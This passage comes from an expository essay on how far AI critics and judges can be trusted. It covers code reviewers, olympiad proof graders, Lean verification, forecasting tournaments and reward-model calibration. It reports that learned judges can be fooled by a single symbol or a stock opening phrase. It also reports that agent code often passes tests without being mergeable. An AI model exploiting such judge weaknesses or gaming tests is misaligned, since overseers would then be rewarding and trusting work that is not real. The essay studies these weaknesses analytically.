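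A larger bonus produces longer reviews, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues did not know which bonus size would be best for training a language model. Finding out would have meant collecting a separate set of training data for each size, which was too expensive.

The planted bugs gave CriticGPT better feedback about misses than about false alarms. A contractor could see immediately whether a review had missed the planted bug, but had to judge from scratch whether a complaint about another line was justified.

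OpenAI also tried the critic on answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who read its review marked the answer down substantially 24% of the time. Second contractors who had no review marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged, and a persuasive but wrong review could also lower a rating.

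### Code reviewers in daily use

By late 2025, OpenAI was running an automated reviewer on every change to its own code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they put precision ahead of recall. Precision is the share of a reviewer's complaints that are right, and recall is the share of real bugs it reports. Developers tend to bypass a noisy reviewer, so a comment should be worth more than it costs:

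P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment that would save an hour is then worth posting if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right, but one that would save only 4 minutes is not worth posting even if it is certain to be right.

CriticGPT saw a single answer, whereas the newer reviewer can read the whole project and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change. Running the code also makes the verdict rely less on fast judgment and more on testing.

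In October 2025, the reviewer handled more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) a day from outside OpenAI. When it comments on a pull request at OpenAI, the author changes the code in response 52.7% of the time. It commented on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests.

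These figures are only a rough measure of precision. A developer may ignore a correct comment about a rare failure, or accept a mistaken one because changing the code is quicker than arguing. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) evaluates a review bot in a similar way, using a language model to check which suggestions appear in the merged code. The company also reports that its mean time to merge fell by 58% after it introduced the bot, but this doesn't show that the code improved.

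Broader data on AI-assisted programming are less encouraging. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites data from the company Faros AI, which monitored 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers still showed gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster. These data don't establish whether automated reviewers eased or worsened those problems. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes now need a later bug fix, but they give no number.

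OpenAI's code reviewer and code generator are the same underlying model given different tasks. This is a little worrying because in Go, both sides in self-play may have shared a blind spot. When the reviewer had less time to think, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. Trębacz and colleagues compare how often the reviewer finds real problems in each kind of code, and so far they see no meaningful weakening. But this is an indirect measure, and it would miss any bug that both the generator and the reviewer overlook.

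### Models that grade written proofs

A proof in ordinary language has no tests to run, so researchers usually compare a model's grade with an expert's. Planted errors help here too. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the score by a chosen number of points on the 0-to-7 marking scheme. Experts also graded the resulting 48 solutions.

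They measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − D/E

D is the average squared difference between two graders' marks, and E is the average expected if the marks were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Because the differences are squared, a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

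Agreement among the experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even when given a correct solution and the marking scheme, and the best model reached only 0.53 without them. The table gives results for four models that had the solution and the marking scheme. A positive error means the model gave too many points.

| Model | Agreement, one attempt | Average error | Agreement, MABGrader | Average error |
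|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | −0.69 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.20 | +2.24 | 0.35 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.35 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | +1.73 | 0.57 | −0.98 |

Ospanov and colleagues propose a slower method, MABGrader, in which the model first writes a case for each grade from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly judges how fair those cases are, giving more attention to the promising and uncertain ones. The improvement does not seem to come just from making more attempts, because taking the most common grade from sixteen separate attempts helped much less. Stronger models than these four have since come out, so the scores will probably soon be out of date.

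Training on planted errors helped mainly when the model had an answer key. Ospanov and colleagues used another model to generate more flawed proofs and trained Qwen3.5-9B on them. Its agreement with the known grades rose from 0.02 to 0.35 when it had the solution and marking scheme, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 when it had neither. It seems to have learned to compare a proof with a key, which is easier than finding an error unaided. (The model was running without its usual reasoning step, so this may understate what such training can do.)

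Other work also finds that graders tend to be too generous. *MathNet* (2026) compared four model graders with human experts on 35 olympiad problems. The model graders gave GPT-5 an average of 87%, while the experts gave it 77%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two averages were almost equal, at 46% and 47%, even though the individual model graders disagreed widely, with scores ranging from 31% to 72%.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on learned judges, cites a test on competition problems in which a language model acting as judge produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. The review also mentions a reward model that passed only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Some judges pass responses with no content. A single symbol or a stock opening phrase produced false positives 80.6% of the time on average with Llama-3-70B as the judge, and 6.0%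 with OpenAI's o1. A model trained against Llama-3-70B could presumably find such a trick quickly.

*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that a model graded proofs in a university course more harshly than the teaching assistants did. The model often found a real mistake but took off more marks for it. It also required more steps to be spelled out, and sometimes marked a solution down for taking a different route from the instructor's. On one late part of a problem, graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on 93% of the grades for solution quality, while the model agreed with each group on only 33%.

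*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has an example of a grader rejecting a valid proof over a convention. The grader expected the proof to build the Borel sets, a standard collection of sets of numbers, from open intervals. The proof used closed intervals, which produce the same collection.

A grader may be too lenient with some proofs and too harsh with others for the same reason. If it judges a proof partly by its resemblance to a textbook proof, it will pass a familiar-looking one with a gap and fail a sound one that skips a routine step. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that the same graders missed planted flaws and flagged standard notation in valid proofs. An AI agent that checked each step, and had to confirm any flaw it suspected, found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs. It passed 8 of the 11 valid proofs and stopped at the other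 three because they left conventions unstated.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) also separates proposing an error from confirming it, so that fewer sound proofs are rejected before an expert sees them. Using several graders involves the same trade-off that OpenAI faced with CriticGPT. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that requiring a unanimous verdict improved precision, while a majority vote improved recall.

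Disagreement with an expert doesn't always mean the model is wrong. In *GTBench* (2026), a set of graph theory problems, two human experts agreed with each other with a kappa of only 0.52 to 0.57. The model grader's kappa with the experts was 0.48 to 0.64, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

### What a Lean check settles

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean, far too much for anyone to read in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it correct the next day.

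They could do this because Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic and what the proof has already established, however well the step is written. The communities confirmed that the files compiled, that the theorem proved was exactly the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also checked nearly 1.5 million declarations and found no errors. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran that kernel on the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

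People still had to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. They were in a good position to do so, because the statement is short and experts had vetted it carefully. Loeffler and Stoll had also published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before there was a proof it could have been written to fit.

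A Lean check can establish that a proof is correct before people understand it. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove outright.

Developers can use Lean to check a critic of written proofs against outcomes that expert grades only approximate. If someone translates a proof into Lean and the kernel accepts it, a critic that rejected the proof was wrong. If the translation fails, the developers learn less about the critic, because the fault may lie in the translation.

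### Code that passes its tests and code that maintainers want

Tests check code less thoroughly than Lean checks proofs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent's code passed the original authors' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand and found that none could be merged without changes.

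Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and one still got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix code that had passed. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average, so the agent's work was still useful.

In a later study, METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review 296 AI-written pull requests from three projects. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without being told which changes were AI-written. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Some of these had poor style or ignored the project's standards,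 but others did not fix the problem or broke other code.

Maintainers approved 68% of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted, so their verdicts are a noisy signal for training a critic. They were more consistent about how close a change was to being ready, rating about 85% of the human-written changes at least 80% ready.

Unlike human contributors, the AI agents had only one attempt and could not respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may well do better. But models can still perform better on benchmarks than at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Those tasks were not specifically about code.

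Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject other correct solutions. In a small check, METR found this problem in one of 27 issues.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Programmers are also better at some judgments about their work than others, as one would expect from fractionated expertise. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI tools.

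The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts did no better, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%.

These developers got quick feedback on whether their code worked, but almost none on how long a task would have taken the other way, because they did each task only once.

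The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for developers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. The study probably missed many tasks where AI helps most, because 30% to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR thinks developers were likely faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

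METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that gave everyone the same task and assigned them an AI model at random. With Claude Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how quickly anyone would have worked without AI. It also gives no more reason to trust developers' own estimates than the 2025 trial did.

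### Which verdicts to trust

Specific complaints about code and proofs have earned the most trust. If a critic reports that an input crashes a program or that a step in a proof doesn't follow, someone can often check the claim in a few minutes. Developers can also use those checks to measure and retrain the critic. Critics still invent errors, but a false complaint usually wastes some time and does little other harm. An overall grade for a proof deserves less trust, especially when the grader has no solution to compare the proof with.

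Critics get much less feedback on their verdicts about whether code is maintainable. The test comes months or years later, when somebody has to change the code. A critic can learn what maintainers accept today, but those decisions are noisy, and an accepted change may still be hard to work with later.

Feedback on security is even worse. McAleese and colleagues give the example of a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". It checks whether the file's path starts with that name, which works for ordinary files but would also let in a file from a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT spotted this flaw, a kind programmers already know about. A less familiar flaw may cause no failed test or complaint until an attacker finds it. Until then, a reviewer that missed the flaw gets the same feedback as one that correctly approved safe code. Trębacz and colleagues warn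 that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, which would be a serious mistake for security.

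## Forecasters, who learn from questions that resolve

Someone who forecasts in March whether a government will fall by June may wait three months for feedback, but the feedback is clear because the government has either fallen or survived. Forecasters are therefore better placed to learn than a code reviewer, who may never hear about a security flaw they missed.

### Resolution and the Brier score

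Forecasting tournaments need questions whose answers everyone will agree on afterwards. The organisers set a deadline and state in advance what will count as each answer. A question "resolves" when they use those criteria to decide the answer. In one tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus, described in *FutureEval Spring Results*, forecasters predicted the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026. The question resolved at $4.103 a gallon, based on official energy statistics. Such questions are hard to write, and Metaculus had to annul 30 of the tournament's 327.

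The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each possible outcome, take the probability the forecaster gave it, subtract 1 if it happened or 0 if it didn't, square the result, and add up:

Brier score = Σ (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 2. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* uses the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would be ousted as Syria's president by the end of 2016. A forecaster who gave Assad a 60% chance of staying would score (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32, because Assad stayed. Suppose the same forecaster was also 90% sure that a company's earnings would beat expectations, an example from Tetlock, in *How much better can we get*, and they didn't. That forecast scores 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, and the average over the two questions is 0.97. Someone who had shrugged and said 50% both times would have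 averaged 0.50. (Some studies count only one of the two terms for yes-or-no questions, which halves every score.)

### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions in the 1980s, after noticing that well-regarded analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. The project ran for almost 20 years. According to *Expert Political judgment*, a chapter on Tetlock's 2005 book of that name, participants divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the specialists were barely more accurate than dart-throwing chimps. Those with less need for a settled answer ("foxes") did better than those with more ("hedgehogs"), as Tetlock and colleagues recall in *Forecasting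 tournaments* (2014).

Kahneman and Klein based their pessimism about long-range political forecasts on this work. Two years after their paper, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a forecasting tournament with questions about shorter periods. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the questions as mostly geopolitical, with horizons of more than a month but less than a year. IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%.

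Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team. Each year they grouped their best forecasters into elite teams of "superforecasters". If the best had just been lucky, most would have fallen back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. Tetlock puts their Brier score at about 0.14, against 0.39 for a typical forecaster and 0.67 for the chimpanzee. A forecaster who always gave about 74% to whatever then happened would score 0.14. Because the superforecasters worked in teams with each other, we can't tell from their record how much of their accuracy came from individual talent and how much from working together.

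The tournament disproved the idea that politics as a subject is unpredictable. There are evidently cues to what will happen in six months, even if they have faded by year ten. The original pessimism about forecasts for the distant future still stands, because the tournament didn't test any. The results also suggest that Tetlock's earlier experts may have done badly partly because they lacked practice, since few pundits ever have their probabilities scored.

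### How AI forecasters caught up

Metaculus runs a seasonal forecasting Cup of about fifty questions, open to both people and AI systems. In spring 2026 humans came first and second, and a system from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who has been working with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. In September AI systems took the top two places, the first time any AI had won the Cup, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

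Fifty questions leave a lot to luck, so the second comparison is more informative. In its FutureEval series, Metaculus takes the ten bots that did best on one set of questions, combines their forecasts, and sets them against a team of ten professional forecasters on another set. The professionals' forecasts stay hidden so that no bot can copy them. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score is:

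100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what actually happened, and 0 means the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the record so far:

| Season | Bots' average score | Statistically clear lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
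| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Nearly all the improvement came between mid-2025 and early 2026. The summer difference is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots doesn't help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weaker bots lowered its score.

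ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, supports the same conclusion with more caveats. Its accuracy index gives 100 to an infallible forecaster and 50 to one who always says 50%. Harford reports 68.9 for the superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models without special tuning. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions. The institute acknowledges in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time.

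Part of the benchmark also uses questions from prediction markets, and the forecasters see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than that price. None, including the superforecasters and the leading AI system, had clearly beaten it. A good score on these questions may therefore show mainly that a forecaster knew when to stay with the market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes a similar complaint, that an AI's forecasts will change whenever market prices do if it is anchored to them. Good Judgment has a financial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, and it concedes that it has few comparisons of its own with AI. The Metaculus result is harder to dismiss, since people and bots there answered the same questions at about the same time.

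However, this result does not measure single-pass judgments. The winning bot in spring 2026 ran several searches in parallel, consulted more than one model and combined repeated forecasts. Metaculus also entered eight pairs of simpler bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned more won in every pair. The professionals had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half. Metaculus's own simple bots, which search once and run a short prompt five times, have done less well. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) notes that the best of them came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but that bot came 33rd of 54 among entrants who answered most of the questions.

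### Training on questions that have already resolved

A person who wants to learn from a thousand forecasts has to live through the events. A model can learn from past ones:

1. The developer takes a question that opened in, say, March and resolved in May.
2. The model sees the question and some news articles published before it opened.
3. It reasons about them and states a probability.
4. The training program scores that probability against the known outcome and adjusts the model so that reasoning of the kind that scored well becomes more likely.

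This removes the delay that makes people slow to learn forecasting. It works only if the model doesn't already know the answer, which can leak in several ways. The model may have read about the event in its original training. A search may return an article that somebody updated after the event. The question itself can also be a clue, because nobody would have thought to ask whether an obscure minister would resign unless the scandal had grown.

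Developers can reduce leakage by using only events later than the model's training data, searching a frozen archive instead of the live web, and generating questions from material that predates the outcome. The cleanest test is still a live one, such as ForecastBench. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) notes that ForecastBench's questions concern events that haven't happened, so there is nothing to memorise or look up. After the spring tournament, people who built bots for Metaculus similarly advised each other to test on real resolved questions and distrust naive tests on the past.

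Leakage would especially damage calibration. Suppose that certain events happen 70% of the time. A forecaster who always says 70% will average a Brier score of 0.42, one who says 90% will average 0.50, and one who says 100% will average 0.60. Training to minimize the Brier score thus rewards honest probabilities, as the squared penalty did for AlphaGo Zero's value output. A reward for merely landing on the right side of 50% would treat 70% and 99% alike. But if the answer is hidden in the articles, 99% really is the best forecast, and a model that learns this will be overconfident on open questions.

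Even when forecasts are scored honestly, ten thousand questions from one spring teach less than their number suggests, because they share the same wars and interest rates. Forecasters can also be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated in particular areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

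### Forecasts about AI itself

AI progress is one of the areas where forecasters have done badly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

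| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
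| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a major open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most on the first two questions, so most other forecasters missed by more. The maths forecasts were the worst. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, adds that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved in November.

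These misses are weaker evidence against the forecasters than their number suggests. Most of the questions depend on how fast AI improves, so anyone who got that wrong would miss nearly all of them together. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is an anomaly to explain. And most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Still, a biased judge is much more likely than an unlucky one to err in the same direction year after year.

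Todd's explanation is that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so many forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Favouring the status quo, which serves forecasters well elsewhere, may also have hurt them. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved "no", and Metaculus's standard prompt has its bots favour the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". That is sound advice for questions such as elections in Nepal, but in an accelerating field it would push every forecast the same way. Lessons from slower fields would then mislead forecasters, as in Hogarth and colleagues' wicked environments. This fits the pattern, but nobody has shown that it is what happened.

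### Events with no precedent

Forecasts of catastrophe from AI are even harder to judge. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) already warned that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. A forecaster's record may be very weak evidence of the accuracy of their catastrophe forecasts, and the long wait for an answer is only one reason.

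Tournaments hardly test small probabilities. If the true chance of a disaster is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% will have a worse Brier score than one who says 1%, but only by 0.00016 on average. A tournament champion could be wrong about rare disasters by a factor of ten and never find out. IARPA's preference for questions with probabilities between 10% and 90% makes sense for ranking people, but it leaves their judgment of rare events almost untested.

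Irreversible events also give lopsided feedback. Suppose that each year one forecaster puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 0.1% and another puts it at 5%. The first gets the better score every year that extinction doesn't happen, and if it does happen, nobody will be left to update the scores.

A government would usually want to know what would happen if it acted. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year before Alexander wrote, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The people Alexander interviewed thought the systems had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead about causes. For example, a recession may follow an opposition victory because a failing economy helped the opposition to win. The institute is now studying this problem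 with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

Forecasters can best answer these doubts by breaking the distant question into nearer ones. Anyone can score forecasts of next year's benchmarks, revenues or automated research, unlike a forecast of extinction, and see whose picture of AI is closer to the truth. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* made many dated predictions of this kind before its dramatic ending. Events have since moved 70–90% as fast as it described, so Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts. Resolved questions also let forecasters correct themselves. Todd identified two mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports better accuracy since. There is also no clearly better source than forecasters, given that AI researchers were off by 28 years on mathematics.

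That seems right as a defence of forecasting AI progress, but it helps much less with forecasting risk. Someone can predict every benchmark correctly and still have no tested skill at judging whether people will be able to control the systems that reach those scores. Nearer-term questions can establish how soon control will matter, but predictions about whether capable AI will lead to catastrophe or safety still depend on arguments that no tournament has scored.

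## Reward models that score chat answers

Most chat answers can't be checked against what happens later, as forecasts can. If someone asks a chatbot how to word an apology, no later event will show which of two drafts was better. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader may prefer one, but neither is the correct answer. Developers collect preferences because they have no better way to judge answers to such tasks, and they usually use the same reward model to score answers to factual questions too.

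### What a score means

The Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952, is the usual formula for turning the gap between two answers' scores into the chance that a rater prefers one of them. If answer A scores 3.1 and answer B scores 1.9, the gap of 1.2 gives A a 77% chance of being preferred. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.26 if the rater chose A and 1.46 if the rater chose B.

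Adding 100 to every score would not change the gaps between them, so a score of 3.1 means nothing on its own. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can identify only differences between scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a developer who wants the probability that an answer is correct must first convert the scores.

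The formula also assumes that answers can be ranked on a single scale. If A beats B 77% of the time and B beats C 77% of the time, then A has to beat C about 92% of the time. Real raters' preferences don't always fit this pattern. According to Lambert, they drift while the raters work, depend on how the comparison is framed, and can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

Liu and colleagues give an example from a dataset called PRISM, in which a user asked two models if they knew who the South African president was. One replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, which was correct. The label records this preference, but not whether the user knew the answer, looked it up, or just liked the longer and more careful reply. A reward model trained on such labels learns to predict approval,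 which is only as reliable a guide to the truth as the raters were.

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. In the simplest case, this score is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the prompt and the answer. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA has 4,096 of these features. The reward model therefore resembles the weighted sums in the lens model, although training normally adjusts the features as well as the weights.

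### How a copy can beat the judge it copies

A model trained to imitate raters can be better than they are. Goldberg (1970) showed this in *Man Versus Model of Man*, using data that Paul Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used 11 personality test scores to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the actual diagnoses.

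Even so, 86% of the models matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg fitted each model to a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, 72% still did better than their psychologists.

| Judge | Correlation with the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
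| Best weighted sum, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The lens model equation explains the result. In Goldberg's data, average matching (G) was 0.68, predictability (Re) was 0.46 and consistency (Rs) was 0.77. A typical psychologist's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or about 0.24, plus roughly 0.05 for things they noticed that the model leaves out, for a total of about 0.29. The model doesn't get the extra 0.05, but it is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31.

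Nine years later, Dawes reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that, for the same patients, models with random weights of the correct sign averaged 0.30, and a model that weighted every test score equally reached 0.34. So the copies did better because they were consistent, not because they had captured subtle clinical wisdom. Kahneman and Klein likewise consider noise in human judgment the only plausible explanation.

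A reward model trained on many people's choices is most like the model of the average psychologist. If the analogy holds, it should beat a typical rater, but not a large panel of raters who all judge every answer. The analogy is loose, because a network with thousands of features can also fit some of the raters' noise, which the psychologist model's 11 weights could hardly do.

### Biases that raters share

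Averaging reduces only the errors that differ from rater to rater. If every rater overrates long answers by half a point and also makes random errors with a standard deviation of one point, averaging 100 raters shrinks the random error to 0.1 points but leaves the half-point bias. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of those judges will reproduce it.

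Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran into a bias of this kind in *WildReward*. They trained reward models on about 186,000 chatbot replies, labelled according to how users had reacted in ordinary conversations rather than by paid raters' comparisons. Users sometimes complained when a chatbot had rightly refused a request, so the researchers had a language model look for unjustified complaints and correct those labels, but it corrected only 572.

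With those few corrections, the smaller of two reward models scored the proper refusal higher in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without them. But on harmless requests, the corrections lowered its accuracy at preferring the helpful answer from 97.0% to 72.0%. Neither version correctly separated requests to refuse from requests to answer, and adding more users with the same complaint would not have helped.

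When Peng and colleagues drew the same amount of data from ten times as many users, the resulting reward models were consistently more accurate. This is what one would expect if individual quirks partly cancel out.

Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of the recorded features did predict survival. Developers could similarly ask raters to record whether an answer cites a source or addresses the question, then use a formula to combine those records. They would still need outcomes to find the right weights, and outcomes are harder to measure for chat answers than for these patients.

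### Calibration, and what counted as the truth

Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort a judge's verdicts into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (share of verdicts in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a reward model makes 100 choices. It is 90% confident in 60 of them and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6%.

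Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, applied this measure to Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They left out the benchmark's Ties category, in which several answers can be correct. Each remaining item has a prompt and four answers, one of which is marked correct. They converted each model's scores for the four answers into probabilities that add up to 1.

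The better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for accuracy on Safety and on Focus, which tests whether a reward model notices that an answer has strayed from the question. It was weakest for Math and for Precise Instruction Following, which tests whether an answer obeys exact constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest this is because safety and relevance are matters of degree, while one small slip can ruin a proof. Their comparison used each model's overall calibration, so it doesn't show that reward models are better calibrated about safety than about maths.

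Two other papers from 2026 report actual error figures. The results on the two benchmarks are not comparable with each other.

| Model | Benchmark | Calibration error | What counted as the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | RM-Bench Normal | 8.81% | The answer the benchmark marks as better |
| WildReward | RM-Bench Normal | 2.76% | The same |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, before reward training | RewardBench | 26.72% | Quality labels checked by GPT-4o and people |
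| Ordinal reward model | RewardBench | 10.62% | The same |
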